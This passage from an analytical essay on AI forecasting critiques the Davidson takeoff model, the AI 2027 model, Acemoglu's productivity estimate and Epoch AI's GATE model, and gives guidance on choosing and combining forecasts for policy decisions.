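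The rate depends on the tasks even below the ceiling. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, they found a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easier tasks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

### Extreme settings

Pushing a model's inputs to extremes can expose assumptions that are invisible at ordinary values. In a critical review of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, for example, the reviewer raised the compute requirement for full automation a thousandfold, from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and kept the requirement for automating 20% of tasks the same. This should delay the later stages of automation without affecting the early ones. Instead, AI in the model automated its first 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner.

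The cause was a formula in the code. It uses the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation to space out all the other thresholds, including those below 20%.

| Share of tasks automated | Requirement with the original inputs (FLOP) | With full automation 1,000 times harder (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

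A wider gap at the top therefore makes the easiest tasks easier, by a factor of about 12 at the 5% level. This affects the rest of the simulation because Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" and spend far more once AI could automate 6% of tasks.

The reviewer rewrote the formula so that the lower thresholds depended only on the 20% level, and the strange result disappeared. The same rewrite changed the forecast more in another scenario, where a simple trick takes AI from 20% automation to 100%. That scenario brought full automation forward by a little over a year in the original code and by 3.4 years in the new version.

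The original formula has some rationale, since if the hard tasks are spread widely in difficulty, the easy ones may be too. But Davidson seems to have chosen it partly for convenience, and a user of the model would have had no reason to suspect that the choice could move a date by two years.

The review also objected to a broader conclusion Davidson drew from the model, that if the difficulty of full automation stays the same, a slower transition from 20% to 100% brings full automation sooner. This follows in the model because widening the gap while keeping the end point fixed makes partial automation start earlier. In the real world, whatever slows the transition might also delay its end. For example, if some tasks are hard to hand over to AI, companies may also struggle to use AI and people together in research. Changing one parameter while holding the others fixed assumes that their causes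 are independent, an assumption that theory-based models are supposed to avoid.

The original forecasting model behind AI 2027 failed an extreme-value test more clearly. It forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's coding work much faster and more cheaply than people. In one of its two main versions, the 80% time horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times sum to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

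One modeller thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought 10 years. The higher requirement would take 28 months longer to reach with constant doubling times, but less than 8 months longer with shrinking ones. With shrinking doubling times, starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays the 1.5-month horizon by only about 15 months, though so low a start should make almost any goal remote. (These figures leave out the extra speed-up from AI helping with research, which the model added separately.) Measurements of the present level of AI capability can't do much to inform a forecast that barely responds to it.

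### Rival curves and the AI 2027 forecast

A computational physicist who examined the AI 2027 model in 2025 also ran the fifth test. He fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 time-horizon measurements then available. One had shrinking doubling times like those in the model, and the other was smoother but also grew faster than an exponential. Both curves fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second a time horizon of a few months.

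He then drew six curves that a forecaster could defend by weighting some data points more than others. Five reached the superhuman coder at dates ranging from 2026 to 2035, and the sixth levelled off before reaching it. He endorsed none of them. He argued that the choice of curve, which the modellers had justified with a few brief arguments, affected the date more than the data did.

Running the model backwards gave another reason to doubt it. Its equation for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was more than 60% faster than in 2022, but one of the modellers had estimated an effect of 3% to 30%. The critic also found that a second version of the forecast, which the modellers preferred, didn't use the benchmark fit described in its documentation. For that step, the forecasters entered their own dates, which were informed by the fit but often quite different from it.

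The modellers accepted several of these points. They agreed that a graph they had shared was not typical of the model's output, withdrew one argument for shrinking doubling times and paid the critic $500. But they rejected his overall conclusion. They argued that although there is little data on important causes such as research automation, leaving those causes out would be a worse error than estimating them by judgement. They considered their model the least bad one available and asked what people should use instead.

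The modellers also defended their assumption that doubling times shrink. Someone who can complete a 100-year project probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, whereas going from a one-day project to a ten-day one may require many. The argument is reasonable for very long tasks, but the modellers conceded that it is weaker for short ones. A revised version of the model let the shrinkage begin later and made its rate uncertain. Its median dates for the superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, but it still gave a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

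The modellers are right that every forecast needs some judgement, including a trend line. But a model can be the "least bad" available and still not be accurate enough to rely on. The critic's tests show that the model's output mainly followed from its authors' judgements. Working out what those judgements imply is useful, as long as readers don't mistake the result for independent evidence.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* tested the scenario itself by comparing its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at roughly $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, and compute growth was mostly on pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. The prediction for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best model reached 74.5%.

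The 65% figure is an average over categories. A simple average over all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern compute. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it considered compute less informative than capability. Its August 2026 estimate was 70% to 90%.

The score for time horizons depends even more on which prediction the growth is compared with. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the original model that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph that the group had published. Anyone who plans to score a model later should therefore save its actual output, code and inputs on the day of publication.

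The scenario placed the rapid transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations assume that the pace in 2025 is a good guide to later years, but a model with a feedback loop gives a reason to doubt that.

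The 2025 grades provide little evidence about the feedback loop because, in the scenario, AI helps only modestly with research that year. By the end of 2026, it makes algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast. If AI is already speeding up research as much as METR's review of Anthropic suggests, and continues to do so, the coming year should be the first in which a causal model with a feedback loop and a plain trend line make clearly different predictions.

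## Forecasting economic impact both ways

Forecasts of AI's economic impact divide in the same way as forecasts of its capabilities. An accounting forecast multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the cost it will save there. A theory-based forecast lets the gains pay for more AI, which then takes over more of the work. The two methods can give very different results. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, expects AI to raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Epoch AI's GATE model, run with its default settings, forecasts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

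### A productivity forecast from three factors

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first circulated his forecast in 2024. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the efficiency with which an economy turns its inputs into output, and it multiplies three factors:

- Tasks that AI could affect make up 19.9% of the economy. The figure draws on a 2023 study that rated which tasks language models could speed up.
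- Within ten years, using AI will be worth the cost for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy.
- AI lowers the cost of each of these tasks by 14.4%. Acemoglu assumed a labour saving of 27%, the average from two experiments, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%). Labour makes up a little over half of the tasks' total cost.

TFP gain = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

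Acemoglu then lowers the TFP estimate to 0.53% because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI will probably save less on harder ones. GDP would rise by more than TFP as companies added capital, but by less than 2% over the decade.

A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 justifies the multiplication. If a task accounts for 5% of the economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources. Businesses will also move workers and capital in response, but in an efficient economy this adds almost nothing at first, because the last dollar spent on them was already earning about the same return everywhere.

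Hulten's result is exact only for small changes. A large fall in a task's cost also changes that task's share of the economy, so the forecaster has to know how easily one task can substitute for another. If the tasks are complements, spending shifts towards those that have not become cheaper, and further savings on the cheaper task have a smaller effect. *AI Economics* (2026), an essay on these forecasts, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates.

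Because the three factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. They differ in how much room they have to rise.

| Factor | Acemoglu's value | TFP gain over ten years if this factor alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy that AI could affect | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 2.9% |
| Labour saved on each task | 27% | 2.4% |

The share worth automating, 23%, has the weakest support, though the share that AI could affect has the most room to rise. The 23% comes from a study of whether businesses would find it worthwhile to automate workers' visual tasks with computer vision at the prices of the time. The study noted that adoption would speed up if costs fell or if providers sold AI as a service to many firms, and both have happened with language models. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the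 price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year. Computing is only part of the cost of adoption, since a company also has to reorganise its work, but 23% still looks low for a ten-year forecast.

Other economists have put higher values into the same formula. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a TFP gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, the median is about 7%, ten times Acemoglu's figure, while the bottom of the range is almost the same as his. The estimates differ because the economists read the evidence on each factor differently. A gap this large doesn't require an extreme value for any factor. If AI could affect 60% of the economy, half of those tasks were worth automating and the labour saving were 40%, the formula would give 6.4%.

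*Contra Acemoglu on AI* accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover AI's whole macroeconomic impact with a formula that excludes the most important channels. One of these is AI's effect on scientific discovery, which he considers unlikely to matter much within ten years. Leaving it out may be reasonable for a forecast of the next few years, but the 0.66% is therefore an estimate of the savings on existing tasks, not a ceiling on how much AI could add to growth.

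### How investment becomes growth in GATE

*GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, models the effect of AI on the world economy as a loop:

1. Investment buys chips. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so one dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year. The price rises when the world expands its stock of chips quickly, because the supply chain can't keep up.
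2. Research spending makes hardware and software more efficient, according to versions of the Jones equation. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new purchases.
3. Part of the resulting effective compute goes to training and the rest to inference, which means running trained models. Inference can make up for a shortage of training to a limited extent. Depending on the setting, it takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to replace a tenfold increase in training.
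4. The size of the largest training run, with an allowance for extra inference, determines the share of tasks that AI can do.
5. Inference compute runs "digital workers" on those tasks. Their number is the compute available for a task divided by the compute needed to match one person.
6. Human and digital workers produce output together with capital and a fixed resource such as land. People consume part of the output, and the rest pays for more chips, research and ordinary capital.

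The fourth step uses a compute requirement like the one in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Suppose full automation takes 10³⁶ effective FLOP, AI can already do 10% of tasks, and this share starts to rise at 10³² FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute then automates another 22.5% of all tasks, so AI can do 55% of them at 10³⁴ FLOP.

In the model, an imaginary "social planner" decides how much output to invest to give the average household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Nobody sets prices or competes for customers. By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute each level of automation will need.

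### GATE's growth results

*GATE* predicts that the world economy will grow 2 to 20 times as fast as its usual 3% a year while automation is under way. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. "Explosive growth", which Potlogea and Ho define as more than 30% a year, requires about 50% to 70% automation.

The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which could go to AI after full automation. If all of it did, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion.

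Epoch AI added three optional frictions to its model to make the results less extreme. One makes developers invest less because they can't capture the full value of their research. Another makes investors unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. A third keeps workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own. With all three on, the economy still grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Near full automation, growth becomes explosive even with these frictions.

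Potlogea and Ho take this robustness as a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that explosive growth is impossible, although they also reject near-certainty that it will happen. The argument has a gap, because their best parameter estimates produced growth and investment figures that they don't believe, so the model must be missing something important. Testing it against three known frictions provides little evidence about whatever is missing. They acknowledge that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until the output looks sensible is forcing the model to give the desired answer.

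Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecast. It recommends using them for general patterns rather than precise numbers. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and advises users to check that a surprising result still appears when they change the settings slightly. According to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, the model still needed calibration with real-world data.

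### Criticism from both directions

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, recommended it for publication and praised its treatment of hardware and software. His main concern was that the model uses a single constant for how well human and AI labor complement each other. Today, an AI system that handles routine tasks makes experienced staff more valuable, but a later system might supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if this constant varied over time or across the economy. He also pointed out that the model leaves out new tasks that people could move into, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs.

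The planner has drawbacks too. Golub observed that competing companies may invest too much in the hope of winning a monopoly, and that they ignore both the harm AI could do and its benefits to others. The optional friction for research is mainly meant to represent underinvestment, but users can also set it to explore overinvestment.

Another critic, commenting on *On Not Feeling the AGI*, objected that the model treats everything people buy as a single good. The critic argued that this excludes the most convincing case against explosive growth, the Baumol effect. When some products become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on products that have not, and slow progress in those products limits the growth of the whole economy. The model applies this effect to the tasks that go into production but not to the things people consume.

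The model has also been criticized as too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the model, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that it in effect ignores superhuman performance. It has no good way to represent AI that researches faster or better than people, or that builds chip factories in new ways. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than what Greenblatt considered most likely. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so he may have missed some features. However, Potlogea and Ho confirm that the model can't produce rapid software self-improvement unless the whole economy also grows at absurd rates.

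*GATE* also assumes that AI without a body can do every job, although much physical work will require robots. This assumption raises its growth forecast, but it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Bottleneck tasks account for very little of the gap between these two forecasts, though sceptics of explosive growth usually point to them. *GATE* combines tasks with a formula that makes them complements, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from the ones it can. But putting Acemoglu's inputs into that formula (a 27% saving in labour on 4.6% of tasks, with labour making up the same share of costs) gives a TFP gain of about 0.7%, almost exactly his own result.

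The forecasts differ because AI in *GATE* takes over many more tasks and can supply far more labour for each one. Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for a share f of all tasks and people move to the remaining ones. Effective labour, the model's combined measure of all the tasks performed, is then multiplied by

(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

The parameter ρ is negative, with a default of −0.65, and a lower value means stronger bottlenecks. If people can't move, the exponent is 1/ρ. The table gives the resulting upper limits for an economy that starts with people doing everything.

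| Share of tasks automated | Default bottlenecks, people move | Default bottlenecks, people can't move | Much stronger bottlenecks (ρ = −5), people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 1.13× | 1.08× | 1.06× |
| 30% | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 50% | 5.8× | 2.9× | 2.3× |
| 70% | 21× | 6.4× | 4.2× |
| 90% | 350× | 35× | 16× |

Even unlimited free labour for 4.6% of tasks would raise effective labour by at most 13%, and the gain would happen only once. For 30% of tasks, the limit is a 2.5-fold increase, or 20% a year over five years. Stronger bottlenecks reduce the gains a great deal, but once AI can do half of all tasks, the gains remain well above Acemoglu's figure. Holding the share at 4.6% therefore rules out fast growth before bottlenecks are considered, while letting it rise to 100% comes close to assuming fast growth, provided that companies use AI as soon as it can do the work.

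That proviso matters because *GATE* counts a task as automated when AI could do it at a reasonable cost. It doesn't include the time companies spend learning to use the technology, rewriting contracts or waiting for regulators. A ten-year lag in adoption would change the eventual level of output only a little, but it would greatly change the growth rate in any given year.

Investment widens the gap between the two forecasts. In Acemoglu's calculation, the 4.6% stays the same whether developers spend billions or trillions of dollars. In *GATE*, more spending automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further spending. Holding AI investment down therefore changes the forecast in *GATE* but not in Acemoglu's calculation, and the same difference appears in forecasts of capability.

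An accounting forecaster could close part of the gap by letting the share of affected tasks grow along a trend. Hulten's theorem would become unreliable as the changes got larger, so the forecaster would need a formula for how tasks combine, such as the one in *GATE*. The forecast would still include no reason for the trend to speed up or slow down.

### Measuring the AI economy

National statistics don't measure the share of tasks that AI performs, and they spread AI activity across industries such as cloud computing, software and professional services. Korinek and McKelvey tried to combine US AI activity in one set of accounts. They estimated how much electricity AI data centres use, converted it into hours of use for each type of chip and multiplied those hours by rental prices.

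| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Growth in spending | | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in physical compute | | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI output | | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Separate estimates from global chip sales showed even faster growth in spending, 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

The last row of the table depends on two adjustments for quality. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey tracked the lowest price per token at each level of benchmark performance. That price fell by 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. Models' answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, which reduced the gain to 16-fold. Spending grew 2.4-fold a year, so the quality-adjusted output of inference rose about 39-fold. For training, they used the older estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold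 a year, and output rose about ninefold.

The total gives both activities equal weight because the researchers found only anecdotal evidence about how companies divide their compute. At the same growth rates, the overall increase would be about 1,500% a year if inference had a quarter of the weight and about 3,000% if it had three quarters. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but under any plausible split the total grows much faster than spending.

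Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP" by treating the sector as an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. It came to about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines, and grew about 2,600% in real terms.

These accounts are useful for testing forecasts of inputs. They show that investment has responded strongly to the prospect of better AI, as it does in *GATE* but not in Acemoglu's calculation. They also show that actual spending is far below the planner's in *GATE*. If American spending on compute kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from $219 billion, it would take more than five years to reach the planner's $25 trillion. The comparison is rough, because the $25 trillion covers the whole world and includes research as well as chips.

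Measures of AI output can't show how much AI adds to the rest of the economy. A model that scores better on benchmarks may not be more useful to a business, and people often use powerful models for simple tasks. Most AI output is also an intermediate good, which companies use up in making other products, so it reaches GDP only through those products. If all the measured improvement in quality had passed straight into final products, real US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound and don't claim that official figures miss that much growth.

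Both kinds of forecast can allow for AI output growing 24-fold a year while GDP grows moderately. In the formula for combining tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour adds little as long as it covers only a few per cent of tasks. Semiconductor output similarly rose enormously while falling prices kept the industry's share of GDP modest. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually break this pattern because it can substitute for labour, whereas better chips mostly made workers more productive. The price of AI services might then fall more slowly, since AI would be competing with human wages instead of with last year's models.

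### Signs of wider adoption in 2026

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) proposes two signs that AI is spreading beyond the companies that make it. The first is a fall in the price of AI services, adjusted for quality. The second is a change in the share of income that goes to AI capital (software, data and computing equipment).

The second sign can show whether businesses are replacing workers with AI. If AI and labour substitute easily, companies respond to a lower AI price by buying so much more AI that its share of income rises. If they are complements, AI's share falls when its price does. For example, if the price of AI capital halves while wages stay the same, the ratio of AI's income share to labour's rises by 41% when the elasticity of substitution is 1.5 and falls by 29% when it is 0.5.

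The preliminary results are mixed. Falling prices alone suggest that AI will spread widely in the coming years. But estimates of how companies respond to prices suggest that companies have invested too little in reorganising their work, and that AI is improving tasks that were not limiting production. Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. Its engineers merged eight times as much code, while the company's overall progress roughly doubled in speed.

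Income shares are also currently hard to interpret. A few frontier developers make most of the investment, so a national average may mainly reflect what is happening inside those companies. Businesses that rent AI through the cloud usually record it as a running cost rather than capital, which hides some of the AI use by other companies.

Bontadini and colleagues cite an estimate that making and using software accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017. Industries that produce software make up only about 6% of the economy outside farming but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in TFP. These figures suggest that a small sector can have a large effect on productivity growth. They are weaker evidence that generative AI has raised productivity, because the acceleration began years before businesses could use it.

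The lower forecasts will be hard to test with such data. Acemoglu's 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to detect among normal fluctuations in productivity. Aghion and Bunel's median of 0.68 points a year should become visible within several years, although economists would still have to separate AI from other causes. The default run of *GATE* is much easier to test, since growth of 23% in 2027 would be unmistakable. If that growth didn't occur, it would count against the model's timing, but not necessarily against its claim about what happens once AI can do 30% or 40% of tasks. To test that claim, researchers would have to measure the share of tasks AI can do and the share businesses have handed over to it.

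## Choosing and combining models for a decision

The best model for a decision is usually the simplest one that includes everything the decision depends on. Choosing it takes four steps:

1. State the question with a date, a definition that someone could check and the decision that depends on the answer. If every plausible answer leads to the same decision, the forecaster can stop there. For example, Sarma and colleagues think a government needs staff who can evaluate AI systems whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.
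2. Ask whether any input is likely to leave its trend before that date, or whether the decision itself would push it off.
3. Ask whether AI's effect on AI research could change the answer within the period.
4. If both answers are no, use an accounting model. If an input will leave its trend, use a causal model that includes the effects of that input. If AI's effect on research matters, add a feedback loop.

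When the answers are unclear, the forecaster can run both kinds of model and compare the gap between their forecasts with the uncertainty in their inputs. In the earlier example where compute growth halves, the forecasts of effective compute differ only slightly after one year but by a factor of eight after five.

### How many models will pass a legal threshold in two years

Suppose that in late 2026 a regulator wants to know how many models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, so that it can hire enough staff. An accounting model is enough. The threshold is based on training compute, so algorithmic efficiency doesn't matter, and AI's help with research matters only if it changes how much compute developers buy. Most of the data centres that could affect the answer are already under construction.

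Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models is a reasonable starting point. The regulator would probably gain more from deciding what counts as a model than from refining the growth rates. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a law could count every deployed variant. Epoch AI reported that discussions about the EU's AI Act suggested it would not cover fine-tuned versions separately.

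Another problem is that Epoch AI's forecast counts only notable models. When it was made, at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them met Epoch AI's criteria for notability. Epoch AI warns that its projections may cover only a fraction of models three or more orders of magnitude below the frontier. The EU threshold could be that far below the frontier by the end of 2028, and the forecast would then leave out many models that the law covers. A regulator that can require developers to report their training compute would have better data than outside forecasters.

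An accounting model would no longer be enough if the law changed developers' behaviour. Sarma and colleagues note that compute thresholds are easy to administer but can encourage developers to game them, for instance by training models just below the threshold.

### What a limit on compute growth would do

Suppose governments are considering a limit on chip supply that would halve the growth of compute, measured in orders of magnitude. They need a causal model because the limit itself would move compute off its trend.

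In the earlier worked example, effective compute grows by 5.9 OOM in five years without the limit. With the limit, the accounting model gives 4.1 OOM, which developers would have reached in 3.5 years without the limit, so the delay is 1.5 years. The causal model gives 3.2 OOM and a delay of 2.3 years. These delays don't depend on how effective compute translates into capability, as long as capability depends on effective compute alone.

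| Assumption | Delay after five years, accounting model | Delay after five years, causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency was growing 10× a year, not 3× | 1.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Researchers have a weight of one third in algorithmic progress | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| The limit stops compute growth completely | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |

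The rate of algorithmic progress is the biggest factor in many other forecasts, but it hardly affects the predicted delay from slower compute growth in the causal model. In that model, halving compute growth eventually halves algorithmic progress too, so overall progress falls to half its former rate, whatever that rate was. In the accounting model, faster algorithmic progress makes compute less important and shortens the delay.

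The delay also depends on what the limit covers. If governments capped only the size of training runs, developers could keep expanding their experiments. In this causal model, algorithmic progress would continue at its old rate and the delay would be 1.5 years, the same as in the accounting model. The delay would be longer if the best algorithms gave smaller gains in smaller runs.

Both models leave out AI's effect on research. If AI systems become able to find better algorithms without more compute, the limit will cause less delay than the table suggests. A forecast covering all five years should therefore include results from a model with this feedback loop, but a forecast for the next year probably doesn't need to.

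### When AI could automate most AI research

A forecast of when AI could automate most AI research needs a feedback loop, because each stage of automation affects how soon the next arrives. It also needs a definition of "most". Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, while the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher is a much more demanding milestone.

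Even the starting point is uncertain. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI speeds up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 if AI's share of the acceleration is the same across the range. The table converts these speed-ups into shares of tasks, again on the assumption that every task is necessary and automated tasks take no time. A further assumption is that the speed-up, minus one, doubles every 5 to 10 months.

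| Speed-up from AI today | Share of tasks automated today | Months until half are automated | Months until 90% are automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 19% | 10 to 21 | 26 to 53 |
| 1.7× | 41% | 3 to 5 | 18 to 37 |
| 2.4× | 58% | already reached | 13 to 27 |

AI may therefore have already automated half of the research tasks at one company, or it may be almost two years from doing so. Automating 90% could take from about one year to more than four. These ranges are still too narrow, because the assumed doubling time of five months comes from an estimate for coding alone, and research as a whole has sped up less. A full causal model would replace that doubling time with equations for compute, staff and algorithms. If experiments limit progress, the later dates could slip by years.

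Forecasters can check the components while they wait. If progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, the ECI scores of its best models should rise by about 30 points a year instead of 15. A rise of only 15 points over the next year would suggest that the estimated speed-up was too high, or that it applied mainly to skills the index doesn't measure. Records of research compute and staff numbers would help show whether AI or ordinary growth in resources caused any speed-up.

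### An expert panel as an outside check

Decision-makers can also compare a model's forecast with the judgement of people who didn't build it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

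The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. A single person who gave the median answers would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057.

The panel's dates are much later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Part of the gap comes from the definitions:

| | Superhuman AI Researcher | AGI in the panel's survey |
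|---|---|---|
| Work covered | AI research | every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | a leading company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks |
| Availability | can be internal to one company | commercially available |
| Cost | no fixed limit | at most five times the cost of human labour |
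| Who decides | the company's preference | a majority of the panel |

AI could meet the narrower definition years before the broader one. The panel's question is also about what panelists will believe, which isn't quite the same as what AI will be able to do. According to a comment on the panel's announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after a critic explained an error involving this kind of question.

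But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the panel also expected slow progress on a measure that METR tracks. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so this forecast implies a doubling time of roughly 18 to 23 months. If the horizon instead doubled every seven months, the long-run pace of METR's 50% horizon, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was much closer to that trend.

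Before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. One measurement isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the experts were too cautious about this component, and perhaps about AGI too. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters and AI experts also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

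The panel's views are still a good reason to take slow scenarios seriously, because many experts may expect obstacles that the AI Futures Model leaves out. To identify them, forecasters would have to compare views on how AI will advance as well as when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round of the survey, which asked for forecasts of whether AI's contribution to its own development will cause an explosion of capabilities.

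### Three ways to combine models

Forecasters with more than one model can feed the results of one into another, average the forecasts or report them separately.

Accounting forecasts work well as inputs that a causal model takes as given. A model of AI research might, for example, take the next two years' compute from a forecast based on data centres under construction. But the forecaster shouldn't enter a fixed trend for something that the causal model calculates. Past algorithmic progress is useful for setting the model's parameters, but it may already include some help from AI. If AI made recent algorithmic progress 1.2 times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude, a measured rate of 3 times a year would have been about 2.5 times a year without AI. Starting from 3 and then adding AI's full effect would count that help twice.

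Averaging is more useful when the models make different mistakes. Forecasters should average probabilities, not dates. If one model has a median of 2028 and another has a median of 2050, the average date is 2039, which may be unlikely under both models. If the first gives an 80% chance that the event happens by 2032 and the second gives 10%, the average of 45% preserves the possibility that either is right.

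Shared inputs reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. Suppose two forecasts of effective compute each have a typical error of 0.5 OOM. If their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.35 OOM. If both rely on the same estimate of algorithmic progress and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging lowers the error only to 0.47 OOM.

Judgement can also be a shared input. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast two of the inputs to its model counts, and its chosen scenarios roughly matched their average answers. Averaging the model's results with the same staff's judgement would count their opinions twice.

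Sarma and colleagues advise readers to understand the models behind forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as independent data points. However, they treat the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute models as a strong signal because they consider the methods independent. That independence is doubtful, since survey respondents and market traders can read the same models and see the same news. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that shared social networks and incentives can produce correlated errors.

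Averaging also misleads when one model omits the mechanism in question. For the chip limit, the average of the two delays is 1.9 years. But the accounting model assumes that fewer experiments wouldn't slow algorithmic progress, so it provides no evidence about whether they would. Giving it half the weight therefore amounts to giving that assumption a 50% chance of being true. A forecaster who believes that can use the average, but one who gives the assumption a 25% chance should expect a delay of about 2.1 years.

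Reporting the two results separately is usually clearer in such a case. The forecaster can say that the limit would cause a delay of 1.5 years if experiments don't affect algorithmic progress and 2.3 years if they do. The reader then knows what the disagreement is about, how much it changes the estimate, and which experiment inside an AI company would help resolve it.

### What a forecast should report

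A forecast written for a decision should include:

- **Inputs:** the value, source and date range of each one, so that others can update it.
- **Exogenous components:** those that the model takes as given instead of calculating. In the model of compute slowdowns, the growth of compute is exogenous and algorithmic progress is not.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the answer changes when each input moves across its plausible range. Inputs that tend to move together should also be changed together.
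- **Conditional results:** a separate answer for each option the decision-maker is considering.
- **Reasons to switch:** observations that would show that the chosen model is no longer suitable.

Sarma and colleagues make a strong case for conditional results. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a government judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in a pilot survey, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict AI acceleration and its effects on society under several hypothetical scenarios.

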